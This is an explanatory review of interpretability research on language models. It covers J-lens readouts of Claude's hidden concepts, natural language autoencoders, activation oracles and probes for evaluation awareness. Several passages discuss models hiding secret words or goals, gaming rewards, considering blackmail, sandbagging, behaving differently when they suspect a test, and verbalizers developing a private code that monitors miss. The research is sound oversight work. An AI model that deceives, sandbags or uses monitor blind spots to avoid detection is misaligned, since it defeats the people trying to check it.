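The experiments so far show that J-lens vectors can change an answer, but a direction outside the J-space might do so equally well. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues needed concept vectors that didn't come from the lens. For two-hop questions, they built probes from average activations and split each probe into its J-space part and the remainder. The J-space part typically explained only 10% to 15% of a probe's variance.

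They did the same for verbal report. In the basic experiment, they asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" appeared in the readout just before the model wrote it, and when they swapped it with "Rugby", the model named rugby. For the harder version, they took activations from prompts such as "Tell me about bread", as Lindsey had, and again split the resulting vectors. The J-space part held about 6% to 7% of the variance this time. They scaled every change to the same size.

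| What the researchers swapped | New concept among the top five words when asked to name it | New answer came top on a two-hop question |
|---|---|---|
| The J-lens vectors themselves | 88% | 60% |
| The J-space part of the separate vectors | 59% | 61% |
| The remainder | 5% | 28% |
| The remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The most informative result is in the last row, where the J-space was held fixed by resetting the relevant J-lens coordinates to their original values throughout the network. The remainder then lost nearly all its effect, so most of its earlier effect came from later layers turning it into J-space content. These tasks therefore depend almost entirely on the J-space, though it is a small part of the representation.

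The result for verbal report is less surprising than the one for reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues selected these directions for their effect on words, so we would expect them to affect which word the model names. Selecting them this way doesn't guarantee that they also carry the middle step of a calculation.

They also planted single J-lens vectors in the user's message and had Claude name an injected thought. Claude named the right concept in most trials, far more often than in Lindsey's experiment. The tests aren't equivalent, though, because here the reply already opened with a claim to have detected something, and Claude only had to supply the word. Planting "lightning" affected what Claude reported but didn't make it write about lightning elsewhere in its reply. One would expect this if the vector gave Claude a concept it could mention, rather than a general tendency to say the word.

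### What works without the J-space

The line-wrapping experiment showed that Claude can use a character count that doesn't appear in the readouts. With a Spanish passage, by contrast, the word "Spanish" appears in the readouts whatever the task, but only some tasks depend on it. Gurnee and colleagues replaced "Spanish" with "French" and compared what Sonnet 4.5 did with the same passage.

| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
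|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether a French sentence interrupts the passage | Yes | Yes |

The results held across eight passages. The bottom two rows matter for reading transcripts with the J-lens because they show that a word in the readout can be accurate, relevant and present at the right moment without causing what the model does. "Spanish" appeared in the readout while the model was writing Spanish, but what the lens picked up wasn't what kept the model writing Spanish.

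The task also determines what gets into the J-space. Sonnet 4.5 can continue a sentence with an adjective when the grammar calls for one, without any word for "adjective" appearing in the readouts. Such words do appear over the same text if the prompt first asks what part of speech comes next. Gurnee and colleagues don't know what moves information into the J-space, and they can't predict whether an arbitrary task will need it. Their working rule is that a model needs the J-space when it must pass a result to whatever operation the context demands, but not when the operation is routine.

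### What a model loses when the J-space is removed

They tested this rule by suppressing the J-space as a whole. At every position in a band of layers, they removed the ten most active J-lens vectors, except those for words among the model's ten most likely next tokens. Without that exception, they might only have stopped the model from saying its answer.

Sonnet 4.5 still wrote fluently after the ablation. Even the heaviest ablation hardly affected its scores on answering multiple-choice exam questions, judging whether a text is positive or negative, or copying an answer out of a passage. But its score on two-hop reasoning fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Its scores on summaries, translations, analogies, sonnets and decoding simple ciphers fell well below those of an intact Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. In ordinary text, the ablated model tended to lose what it had silently inferred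 from the context, such as the nationality of a botanist behind a species name, and to produce something generic instead.

A model can do arithmetic with or without written steps. On a set of grade-school maths problems, ablation did much less damage when Sonnet 4.5 wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly. A model that answers directly has to keep 21 in the J-space while it works out 42. If it writes "21", it can read the number back from the text instead. Written reasoning and the J-space can both hold intermediate results, which fits the argument that hard tasks push a model to write. Nanda expects readings of this working memory to become a more important backup to reading the chain of thought as models become able to do more before each word. He doesn't think reading the chain of thought will work forever.

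The distinction between reasoning and habit only roughly matches the distinction between tasks that need the J-space and tasks that don't. Anthropic says Claude can recall simple facts without the J-space, but the heavy ablation also sharply lowered Sonnet 4.5's score on trivia questions, possibly because many of them combine several clues. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that one could define a task as automatic if the model can still do it after the ablation. That definition is legitimate, but it would make the claim that automatic tasks survive ablation true by definition.

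Ablation is also imprecise. Nanda warns that J-lens vectors are noisy estimates, so removing one takes out only a fraction of the concept and may disturb something else that shares its direction. The selective pattern of damage is evidence against general disruption as the whole explanation, as is the effect on Claude's descriptions of experience. Removing part of the J-space made Claude's accounts of its own stream of consciousness flat and mechanical, while changes of the same size in other directions barely affected them. Claude's descriptions of what another person was feeling flattened in the same way, so the effect isn't specific to the model's reports about itself.

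### Is it a global workspace?

Gurnee and colleagues interpret these findings using global workspace theory, from neuroscience. According to the theory, the brain has many specialised processors that work in parallel and outside awareness. Information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a small shared workspace that all the processors can read. They claim that the J-space plays a similar role in Claude.

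Part of the evidence is that one representation can serve many purposes. The same swap of "France" for "China" changed Claude's answers about the capital, the language and the continent, each correctly. Of 192 such trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 succeeded, and 101 did when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps failed mostly where the original concept was only weakly present in the J-space, and number words did worst. The model's wiring provides further evidence. In the middle layers, feed-forward steps amplify J-lens vectors about ten times as strongly as random directions. A small set of attention heads, the units that move information between positions, specialises in relaying these vectors. When the researchers disabled the 1% of heads that do this most, Claude reported injected thoughts in 9% of trials, down from 54%.

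Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two of the neuroscientists who developed the brain version of global workspace theory, respond in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* They call the work a landmark because it provides a mechanistic version of their theory that researchers can test. They are most interested that the structure emerged in training without anyone designing it. They also list features of the brain's workspace that the model lacks. Loops between brain areas sustain activity in the human workspace, while information in a standard language model passes through the layers once for each token. The brain version also predicts dedicated neurons, but the J-space shares its dimensions with everything else the model represents.

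They also asked whether concepts enter the J-space in an all-or-nothing way, as the theory requires. In humans, a faint image either reaches awareness or doesn't. Gurnee and colleagues added an experiment in which they blended the starting vectors of two country names in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In the early layers, the activation matched the proportions of the blend. From a depth of about 38, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched at a threshold. Dehaene and Naccache accept this as a sign of limited capacity, though they are unsure whether the limits resemble human ones.

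The researchers thought 25 active vectors was a high figure, since most estimates of human working memory are three or four items. It probably overstates the number of ideas, since the readout already held "whale", "fish" and "ocean" after Claude had read only the word "shark". When Claude read a long list of unrelated words, only about six of them were present at a time across all the middle layers, and one or two at any single layer. When the list changed from animals to colours, the animals disappeared within a few words.

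Among the philosophers and consciousness researchers who responded, Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long set out three claims of increasing strength in the *External commentary*:

- Some representations in the model are available for report and flexible reasoning (a privileged set).
- Those representations form a connected whole, in which the current contents influence what enters next and shared mechanisms carry their effects (a privileged stream).
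- The stream also links specialised modules and broadcasts to all of them (a workspace as the theory describes it).

They find strong evidence for the privileged set and suggestive but inconclusive evidence for the stream. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown any modules. Butlin and his co-authors also object to treating the broad influence of J-lens vectors as proof of a single system. The lens selects directions that affect future words, so it should find influential ones even if each acts by a separate route.

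For someone who wants to read a model's hidden concepts, whether the structure is a single stream matters much more than whether it deserves the name "workspace". If all reportable concepts pass through shared machinery, a better lens might find most of them. If they reach the later layers by many unrelated routes, success in reading concepts such as spiders and sums is weaker evidence that the same lens would find a plan or a suspicion.

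The respondents disagree about consciousness. Butlin and his co-authors regard the results as the most significant evidence so far from research of this kind, but remain highly uncertain whether the models experience anything. Dehaene and Naccache doubt that a separate question about experience will remain once researchers understand the processing. Nanda sets aside the comparison with the brain and says the paper didn't much change his view of whether models are conscious.

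### A replication on an open model

Anthropic has released code for the method. Nanda and two colleagues used an advance draft to repeat parts of the work on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model, with a lens built from only 25 prompts. Nanda writes that they replicated the core claims, but the detailed results are more mixed.

| Experiment | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Swapping the item the model reports | Weak but positive effect |
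| Holding a concept in mind on request | Moderate success |
| Distinct bands of layers | Present, but less clean than in Claude |
| Hidden concepts in multilingual prompts | Replicated, for both reading and swapping |
| Two-hop questions | Swapping the intermediate worked less well than swapping the answer |
| Planned rhymes and arithmetic | Did not replicate |

The two-hop result matters most because it bears on the main evidence that models reason through the J-space. A model asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne could first find "France" and then look up "Paris". Or it could combine a general representation of Frenchness with the fact that the answer must be a capital, without identifying France as a separate step. In that case, swapping "France" for another country would work only because it roughly amounts to swapping "Paris" for another capital. The timing evidence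 from Claude counts against this explanation. It remains possible for Qwen, where swapping the answer always worked better, and Nanda thinks the questions his team used may have been too easy to require two steps.

He attributes the failures with rhymes and arithmetic to possible mistakes by his team or to a weaker model, and either explanation could be right. For now, the clearest demonstrations of hidden steps come from one company's models. The readouts themselves seem to carry over better. His team also noticed words in Qwen's J-space that Claude's researchers hadn't described, such as Chinese characters for "what does this mean" when the model read an ambiguous sentence.

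### What a list of words leaves out

The J-lens can only identify concepts that have their own token. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in a text the model reads, shows up as "prompt" and "injection" on separate lines, and the reader has to put them together. Some models split numbers into digits, so a hidden 22 has no token of its own. A concept may also be spread so thinly over many words that none of them ranks highly. Nanda suggests this as one reason the lens does poorly at revealing that a model is gaming its reward, since "reward" alone could mean many things. Gurnee and colleagues have a method for building vectors for longer phrases, but expect it can be improved.

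In the middle layers, most lists contain words that a person can connect with the task, but at some positions Gurnee and colleagues couldn't interpret the top entries. These entries might be noise from the averaging, concepts without a one-word name, or meaningful content that nobody has recognised. The team hasn't measured how often this happens. People can also make the opposite mistake, because anyone who looks for a story in a list of ten words will often find one. Nanda expects many false positives and would use the lens to suggest hypotheses, which then have to be confirmed with other methods. This matters especially in safety tests, where words such as "fake" and "secretly" have appeared in readouts.

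Even a perfect list would not show how its words relate to each other. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" suggest an obvious thought, but "dog", "man" and "bite" leave open who bit whom. The model may well track the difference, perhaps with separate representations for a dog that acts and a dog that is acted on, but the J-lens would list "dog" for both. If a readout contained "engineer", "threat" and "blackmail", it could mean that the model was considering blackmail, that it expected the engineer to attempt it, or that it had recognised blackmail as an option and rejected it.

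## Reading hidden concepts as sentences

A list containing "engineer", "threat" and "blackmail" leaves open who is threatening whom, but a sentence can state it. To get sentences, researchers give an activation to another language model, called a verbalizer, which describes the activation or answers a question about it. But the verbalizer can write a fluent, plausible sentence whether or not the activation supports it.

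### Putting an activation into a prompt

*Patchscopes* (2024) and *SelfIE* (2024) get sentences out of activations without training a new model. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) explains how both work. Suppose a model has read "the animal that spins webs" and we save its activation at the last word. We then run the same model on a second prompt, such as "The name of the animal is", and replace one of its activations with the saved one. If the model continues with "spider", the saved activation probably held that concept. The logit lens is a special case of this method, in which the activation goes directly to the final step.

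An untrained model often handles the transplanted vector badly, because it has never received a middle-layer activation in that place. Researchers usually insert the vector at every layer and count a success if any of the resulting texts contains the right answer, so the method will sometimes be right by luck.

### Training a model to answer questions about activations

LatentQA, which Pan and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains the verbalizer to answer questions about a model's activations. Barez and colleagues describe its training data as triplets of an activation, a question and an answer. For example, researchers instruct a model to talk like a pirate and record its activations during a conversation. They then train the verbalizer to answer questions such as "What is the assistant's tone?" from those activations. They know the right answer because they wrote the instruction, or had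 another model write it.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, wanted a verbalizer that could answer any question about an activation, including questions unlike those in its training. They trained their oracles on about a million examples of three kinds:

- questions about a model's instructions, taken from LatentQA
- yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review is positive
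- passages in which the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the ones whose activations it received

The last kind needs no labels, so researchers can make more of it from any text. To ask the oracle a question, they put placeholder tokens in its prompt. At each placeholder, they rescale one activation to the length of the vector already there and add it to that vector.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models trained to keep secrets. In one set, called Taboo, each model had learned to give hints about a word such as "moon" without writing it. The oracle had been trained only on activations from the original model, before it learned a secret. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On another task, where models followed coded instructions and hid them, the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52%.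 For each task, the researchers wrote two questions, used separate prompts to choose the better one, and reported its result.

The wording of a question matters because it can suggest the answer. If an oracle is asked "Does the model think the user is Russian?", the question itself raises that possibility, and the oracle can say yes because it sounds plausible. "What is the user's first language?" gives away less, but still implies that the activation relates to language. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained oracles, simple rewordings moved the scores by about 10% in either direction. One oracle, asked to explain an assistant's answer about electronic locks, made up a story about a memorable brand name. The researchers used a minimal training recipe, so better oracles may do this less.

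Supervised training also needs questions whose answers researchers already know. Such questions are easy to write about a pirate's tone but much harder to write about what a model was thinking when it behaved strangely.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced the natural language autoencoder, or NLA, in May 2026, and Slava Chalnev developed a closely related method independently. An NLA needs neither questions nor labelled answers. It relies on the idea that if one model describes an activation and another can rebuild the activation from the description alone, the description must carry much of the same information. It works as follows:

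1. The model under study reads a text, and researchers record its activation $h$ at one token. In most of the Claude experiments they used a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network.
2. The verbalizer, a copy of that model, receives a fixed prompt asking it to describe a vector. The activation takes the place of one token's starting vector. The verbalizer then writes a description $z$, made up of four or five short snippets.
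3. The reconstructor, another copy cut off after the layer that $h$ came from, reads $z$ but never sees $h$ or the original text. A learned linear map and a constant turn its own activation at the last token into a guess, $AR(z)$.
4. The training program compares the guess with the original.

The two copies train together to minimise the average squared distance between them:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - AR(z)\rVert^2\right]$$

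The program first scales every activation to length 1. In two dimensions, if $h$ is (0.6, 0.8) and the guess is (0.8, 0.6), each number is off by 0.2, and the loss is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08.

The reconstructor learns to predict $h$ from the description by ordinary regression, where calculus gives the direction in which to adjust each weight to shrink the error. This doesn't work for the verbalizer, because it affects the error only through its choice of words, and a word can't be changed by a small amount. So the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning. In the versions for open-weight models, it writes several descriptions of the same activation, and each earns a reward of $-\lVert h - AR(z)\rVert^2$. If three descriptions produce errors of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, training makes the third more likely and the first less likely.

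This loss doesn't require the description to be in English, or even to make sense. Untrained copies wrote nonsense, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues added a warm start. They gave Claude Opus 4.5 snippets of text and asked it for the four or five features that a model predicting the next word must be "thinking about". They then trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. During later reinforcement learning, a penalty kept the verbalizer from drifting too far from the style it had learned. In early experiments without a warm start, some descriptions became garbled even as the reconstructions improved.

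During the warm start, before the verbalizer gets any reward for accuracy, it learns to imitate Claude's guesses about what a model might be thinking. Claude made those guesses from the text, without seeing any activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

### What a good reconstruction proves

Researchers measure how well an NLA rebuilds activations by the *fraction of variance explained*, or FVE:

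$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert h - AR(z)\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert h - \bar{h}\rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. The denominator is the error we would get by ignoring the description and always guessing the average. If that error is 0.5 and the NLA's is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. A perfect reconstruction scores 1. The warm start alone usually reached an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

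Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that FVE only tests whether a description picks out the right activation, so an FVE of 0.7 does not mean that 70% of the description is true. In their example, a readout describes a state as responding to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the model as deciding to soften bad news. The first claim might be enough to locate the activation. Replacing the second with a false claim, for example that the model is estimating the reader's social class, could then leave the score almost unchanged.

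An experiment in *How robust are natural language autoencoders* shows that two NLAs can reconstruct almost equally well even when one makes far fewer accurate claims. The researchers trained both NLAs for a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B. They gave one the normal warm start and the other a warm start on false statements about each text, which they had Claude write. After reinforcement learning, the normal NLA had an FVE of 0.70 and the other had 0.68. Claude Opus 4.8 checked their claims against the original texts and rated 7.6% of the normal NLA's claims as accurate, compared with 0.7% of the other's. Reinforcement learning had lowered the normal NLA's accuracy from 21%.

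A likely reason is that reconstruction depends mostly on a small part of each description. Even when Claude was trying to write falsehoods, it almost always quoted the text's last word correctly. An NLA trained to write only the final snippet, the one about the last token, still reached an FVE of 0.67. Reinforcement learning removes material that is useless for reconstruction. When the researchers had Claude end every summary with a demand that Carthage be destroyed, the demand disappeared from the readouts within 100 rounds of training. But a false claim that varies with the text can survive, because the reconstructor can learn what it usually goes with.

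These were small NLAs, and Anthropic's are much more accurate. But the one for Opus 4.6 has an FVE of only 0.61, so a more truthful NLA can have a lower score. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) also found that, within single training runs, the readouts became less useful for identifying when a book was written, or which technique the model had used on a maths problem, while reconstruction kept improving.

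*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) used an NLA's reconstructor to compare competing descriptions of the same activation. The NLA's own description beat descriptions of activations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. Against a copy of itself with one claim made false, it won only 60.2% of the time, which could be chance given 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 points. This isn't surprising, because training never requires a description to rule out a nearly correct alternative. But safety reviewers often need to make such distinctions, for instance between a model that considered blackmail and one that expected it.

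### From "rabbit" to "mouse"

Reconstruction can't establish which parts of a readout are correct, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested several readouts in other ways. In the rhyme experiment, for example, editing "rabbit" to "mouse" in the readout from Claude Opus 4.6 changed how the model ended its couplet.

The edit covered every part of the rabbit rhyme, so "habit" also became "house" and "carrot" became "cheese". The steering direction was the difference between the reconstructor's outputs for the two versions:

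$$\Delta = AR(z_{\text{mouse}}) - AR(z_{\text{rabbit}})$$

Subtracting cancels whatever the two texts have in common, including any false claims that the edit left alone. The researchers then added this direction to the model's real activation at the line break:

$$h \rightarrow h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert \frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}$$

The strength $\alpha$ sets the length of the added vector relative to the activation. At 0.5, the vector is half as long as the activation, which is a large change. At strengths of 0.5 and above, the model stopped writing "rabbit", but the steering still worked only about half the time.

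A stricter version of the test replaced the activation with the reconstructed "mouse" activation instead of adding a direction to it. This had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it reliably produced "mouse" in Claude Haiku 3.5, where earlier research had shown which layer held the plan and the NLA read from that layer. The replacement may have failed on Opus because the plan mattered more at another layer, or because the reconstruction was too rough.

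The experiment is good evidence that the readout picked up something that affects the rhyme, though the edit may only have promoted the word "mouse". To avoid that problem, another experiment changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in a readout about which numbers would earn a reward. The model's choice of number shifted, even though the edit didn't specify which number to choose. Šekrst and Geld reply that the model may respond to such a vector as it would to a prompt stating the same thing. The state would then affect the choice, but it could be a belief, a representation of the instructions or a leaning towards one output.

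### Why Claude answered in Russian

The other test began with an unexplained fault in early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes replied in Russian, Arabic or another language to a prompt written entirely in English. In one such transcript, the readouts repeatedly described the user as a Russian speaker writing in English. "Russian" appeared in the readouts before the model reached "vodka", a word in the prompt that might have suggested Russia. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

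They then searched the readouts of five transcripts, in each of which the model switched to a different language. In all five, mentions of that language appeared in the readouts well before the model wrote in it, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. This rules out the possibility that the verbalizer just mentions foreign languages often.

The readouts suggested a possible cause in the training data, where foreign prompts might have been translated into English while the replies stayed in the original language. Training on such pairs would have taught the model to look for faint signs of a user's "real" language. The researchers searched the data and found such examples.

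This success is more persuasive than the rhyme in one respect, because the readouts led to a fact outside the model that anyone with access to the data could check without deciding whether the model truly "believed" the user was Russian. The fact would also have been hard to find with an activation oracle, since nobody would have known to ask about the user's first language.

### Testing the readouts for a private code

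Because the verbalizer and the reconstructor train together, they could develop a private code. The order of the snippets or an odd choice of synonym might give the reconstructor information that no human reader would notice. The readout would then look like an ordinary description even though the reconstructor was relying on something other than its plain meaning.

To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the readouts, shuffled their snippets and translated them into French, all of which kept the meaning, and then measured how well the reconstructor still did. If a code depended on exact wording, paraphrase or translation should have destroyed it. The FVE fell only slightly, and the gap between the original and altered readouts didn't widen during training. Removing contradictions or compressing a readout to two or three sentences lowered the FVE substantially, but those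 changes also remove information, so the drop isn't evidence of a code.

Denamganaï got a similar result with another NLA, using a model that had no part in its training to rewrite its readouts. Rewriting a readout moved the reconstruction only 2.1% as far as replacing it with a description of a different activation. So current NLAs seem to convey information through the ordinary meaning of their words, though Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think enough further training would probably produce a code.

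They also compared the readouts with the features that sparse autoencoders found in the same activations, and generally saw strong agreement. The comparison is useful because sparse autoencoders don't write sentences, so they can't embellish them. But their features are often broader than the claims in a readout. A feature for Korean history would support a claim about either of two Korean kings, even if only one of the kings was in the text.

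### How often the readouts are false

A *confabulation* is a claim in a readout that neither the activation nor the context supports. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counted confabulations by running the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary texts and having Claude Haiku 4.5 split each readout into claims and check them against the text. The table shows their results, as reported in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, with examples from a text about Korean historical records.

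| Kind of claim | Example | Share that fits the text |
|---|---|---|
| Theme | The text is about records of the Joseon dynasty | 64% |
| Named person or thing | The text mentions a figure called Jungjong | 28% |
| Specific detail | An exact quotation | 24% |

Most named things and details were therefore wrong, but the errors were usually close to the text's subject. For example, one readout named a particular chronicle of the Joseon dynasty that the text didn't mention. Haiku misjudged some claims, so the percentages are approximate.

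Claims that the NLA repeated across tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers found this by running it on the last ten tokens of each text and counting how often each claim from the final token had already appeared. They therefore recommend reading for themes that persist across tokens and confirming anything important by another method. Anthropic was less guarded in its public announcement, which introduced NLAs as a method that "does speak for itself".

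The reconstructor gives a weaker signal. Deleting a true claim usually hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to judge individual claims. Deleting a false claim related to the text also hurt more than deleting an unrelated one. Šekrst and Geld take this as a sign that the reconstructor responds to how close a claim is to the subject, and that true claims matter most to the reconstruction mainly because they are closest.

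The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, so more of the same training is unlikely to help. Bazzani and Mossing got better results by adding a short final phase in which a judge rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. This made a small model's readouts substantially more accurate, with little loss on other tests except in detecting injected concepts. When they used the judge throughout training, the readouts became vague and full of hedges, since a verbalizer can avoid false claims by claiming less.

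### Claims about the text and claims about the thinking

All these rates are for claims about the text the model was reading, which researchers can check against the text itself. They can't check a claim such as "the model suspects a trick" this way, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say explicitly that their results don't cover such claims. The tests of whether readouts become more informative have the same limit, since a language model given the full text would probably do well on them too.

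Claims about thinking could be more or less reliable than claims about themes. The reward might favour them, if describing what the model is doing with a text helps to rebuild the activation. But the verbalizer first learned to describe a model's thinking from Claude's guesses, and Claude had no right answer to check them against.

Repetition may also help less here. It separates true claims from false ones when the errors vary from token to token, as an invented quotation probably would. If a verbalizer had a general habit of describing models as suspicious, "suspicious" would recur at every token and still be wrong. Comparing different transcripts is a better check for such a habit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made this comparison for languages in the Russian case, and also for suspicions of being tested.

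### Reading the activation or guessing from it

The main objection to verbalizers is that they may infer more than the activation holds. Suppose an activation contains only "vodka" and "informal English". A capable verbalizer could infer "a Russian speaker writing in English" on its own. The sentence would then describe the verbalizer's reasoning, even if the model under study had never drawn that conclusion. A linear probe is much less able to do this because it only multiplies and adds.

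Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that this could happen, and that nobody can tell which part of an activation led to which part of a readout. They speculate that an NLA has less to infer from because it receives one activation, not the whole conversation. They add that it isn't given a question that could steer it towards a particular answer, and that it is rewarded for describing the activation completely, not for hiding what the model would lie about if asked. None of this prevents an NLA from making a plausible guess that happens to improve the reconstruction.

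The best evidence for the objection comes from earlier verbalizers. Li and colleagues tested Patchscopes and LatentQA on standard questions, such as which currency a country uses. They also gave the questions to an ordinary copy of the model that saw the text but no activations. For Llama 3.1 8B, this copy averaged 64%, the same as the LatentQA verbalizer and well above the 38% for Patchscopes. Success on these questions therefore doesn't show that a verbalizer found anything beyond the text. It could rebuild the text from the activation and answer from that, a problem researchers call *text inversion*. Li and colleagues did this deliberately, using a separate model to reconstruct the text, and matched the LatentQA verbalizer on most of the questions.

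Li and colleagues then invented people with made-up countries and favourite foods, and taught these facts to the model under study but not to the verbalizer. Neither method got any answers right. In the reverse experiment, only the verbalizer knew the facts, so a faithful reading would not have contained them. The LatentQA verbalizer still gave the favourite food it had been taught 45% of the time. Each attribute had at most ten possible answers, so luck may explain some of this, but the verbalizer was clearly using its own knowledge. The experiments used models with about 8 billion weights and didn't test NLAs, but an NLA's verbalizer is also a language model with its own knowledge.

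The secret-word models provide evidence on the other side. Training a verbalizer on the original model can't teach it which word a later version will learn to hide. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), NLAs applied unchanged to 12 such models stated the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions. Where the model had already written hints, the verbalizer might have inferred the word from them. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues subtracted the original model's activations from those of the secret-keeping model and had an NLA describe the difference. The subtraction should remove much of what both models represent about the text, yet the NLA still recovered the word for most of the models. Verbalizers can therefore read at least some of what a model has learned beyond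 their own training.

Bazzani and Mossing tested whether NLAs reveal things a model can't or won't report. Mossing also worked on the original NLA paper, so the test was not independent. They asked the small model Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age, the period of a book or an essay writer's native language. Under almost all of 32 ways of asking, Qwen was more accurate when it read a few NLA readouts of its own activations than when it read the text. So the readouts contained useful information that Qwen didn't report when it had the text. But Claude Opus 4.8, given only the text, was much more accurate than Qwen was with either the text or the readouts. The text therefore contained enough clues for a more capable model, and the verbalizer, rather than Qwen, may have made some of the inferences.

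Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether a readout could reveal why a model had made a mistake. Qwen sometimes gave a wrong answer because of a misleading hint, and sometimes would have given the same answer without it. Readouts became better at separating these cases early in training, but neither longer training nor any of the improvements to the NLA helped after that. They cite a later study by Karvonen and colleagues in which several activation-reading methods, including NLAs, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether editing the prompt would change a model's behaviour. One activation may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances. If so, a readout could describe the activation accurately without explaining the behaviour.

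Šekrst and Geld accept the advice to treat readouts as hypotheses and confirm them by other means, but argue that it works best where it is least needed. Researchers can check a readout about a rhyme by steering the rhyme, and one about training data by searching the training set. For a hidden goal, they know the truth only in models where they planted the goal themselves.

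## Detecting an unspoken suspicion of being tested

A readout of a model's suspicion that it is being tested is as hard to confirm as a readout of a hidden goal. But researchers can make a situation look more or less like a test and check whether the readout changes to match.

A safety test should predict what a model will do in ordinary use, but it fails to do so if the model behaves well only because it has noticed the test. Testers usually look for this evaluation awareness in the chain of thought, where they can find it only if the model writes it down.

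### Four claims that need different evidence

Researchers use "evaluation awareness" for at least four things. In the table below, GPQA is a well-known set of difficult science questions.

| Claim about the model | Example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| It recognises a test's format | It represents a question as typical of GPQA | A reading that separates benchmark questions from other text |
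| It believes its present situation is a test | It represents the person asking as an examiner, not a chemist | A reading that falls when the same task comes from a believable user |
| The belief changes its behaviour | It doesn't blackmail an engineer because it takes his emails for props | A change in behaviour when researchers alter the belief, larger than when they alter something unrelated |
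| It mentions the test | It writes "this looks like a test" | The text itself |

Any of these can be true without the others. A chemist who pastes a GPQA question into a chat to check an answer isn't testing the model, even though the prompt looks like a benchmark. A fictional office scenario with many emails can make a model suspicious even if it doesn't resemble any benchmark. The belief may also have no effect on behavior, since a model that takes a chemistry question for a test still has reason to answer it correctly. And a model can behave differently in tests without believing it is being tested, if training has taught it to respond differently to prompts that look like tests.

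### What a probe for tests picks up

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, looked for a direction in the activations of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, that separates tests from ordinary use. They built probes from pairs of texts. In one pair, both texts contain a question about whether the model is aware of being evaluated, but one ends with the answer "yes" and the other with "no". The probe is the average difference between the activations at the two answers. Six training sets and 80 layers gave them 480 probes, and they kept the best layer for each set.

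To classify a prompt, the researchers averaged the probe's score over all its tokens and compared the average with a threshold. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

| What the classifier used | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The preferred probe, at layer 23 | 0.816 |
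| The number of special characters in the prompt | 0.598 |
| The length of the prompt | 0.584 |
| Random directions at the same layer | 0.517 |

The probe's score is somewhat inflated because the researchers chose its layer using the same prompts on which they report the score. They did not choose layers for the random directions in this way. This difference is unlikely to explain a gap of 0.3, and the probe also did best of the six on other collections of benchmark questions and real users' requests.

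It is much less clear that the probe detects a belief. When Nguyen and colleagues read the prompts with the most extreme scores, the test-like ones tended to contain more formatting and structure. The probe scored some maths questions from real users as test-like because they resembled benchmark problems. A probe that detects a test's format would probably make these mistakes.

They then applied the probe to four sets of prompts that other researchers use to study deception. It classed as test-like every prompt in an insider-trading set, 94% of a set about sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), 81% of a set about role-playing and 37% of a set called AI Liar. The AI Liar prompts are concise and describe more realistic situations, which may explain the lower figure. In the sets that contained scripted conversations, the conversations in which the assistant deceived someone tended to score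 as more test-like than the honest ones. The probe might therefore respond partly to deception, in which case a high score on a deception test could reflect the deception rather than a suspicion of being tested.

Steering gave little evidence that the direction affects behaviour. The model correctly answered 58.6% of questions about hazardous knowledge, but only 15.6% when a prompt told it to underperform. Steering along the probe directions recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy, or about two percentage points. Adding a sentence to the prompt to make the model think it was in deployment recovered 83%. Features from a sparse autoencoder recovered up to 25%, but a feature for Japanese emoticons recovered almost 22%, so it is hard to attribute these gains to test awareness. The model was also underperforming because it was told to, which is a poor proxy for underperforming because it suspects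 a test.

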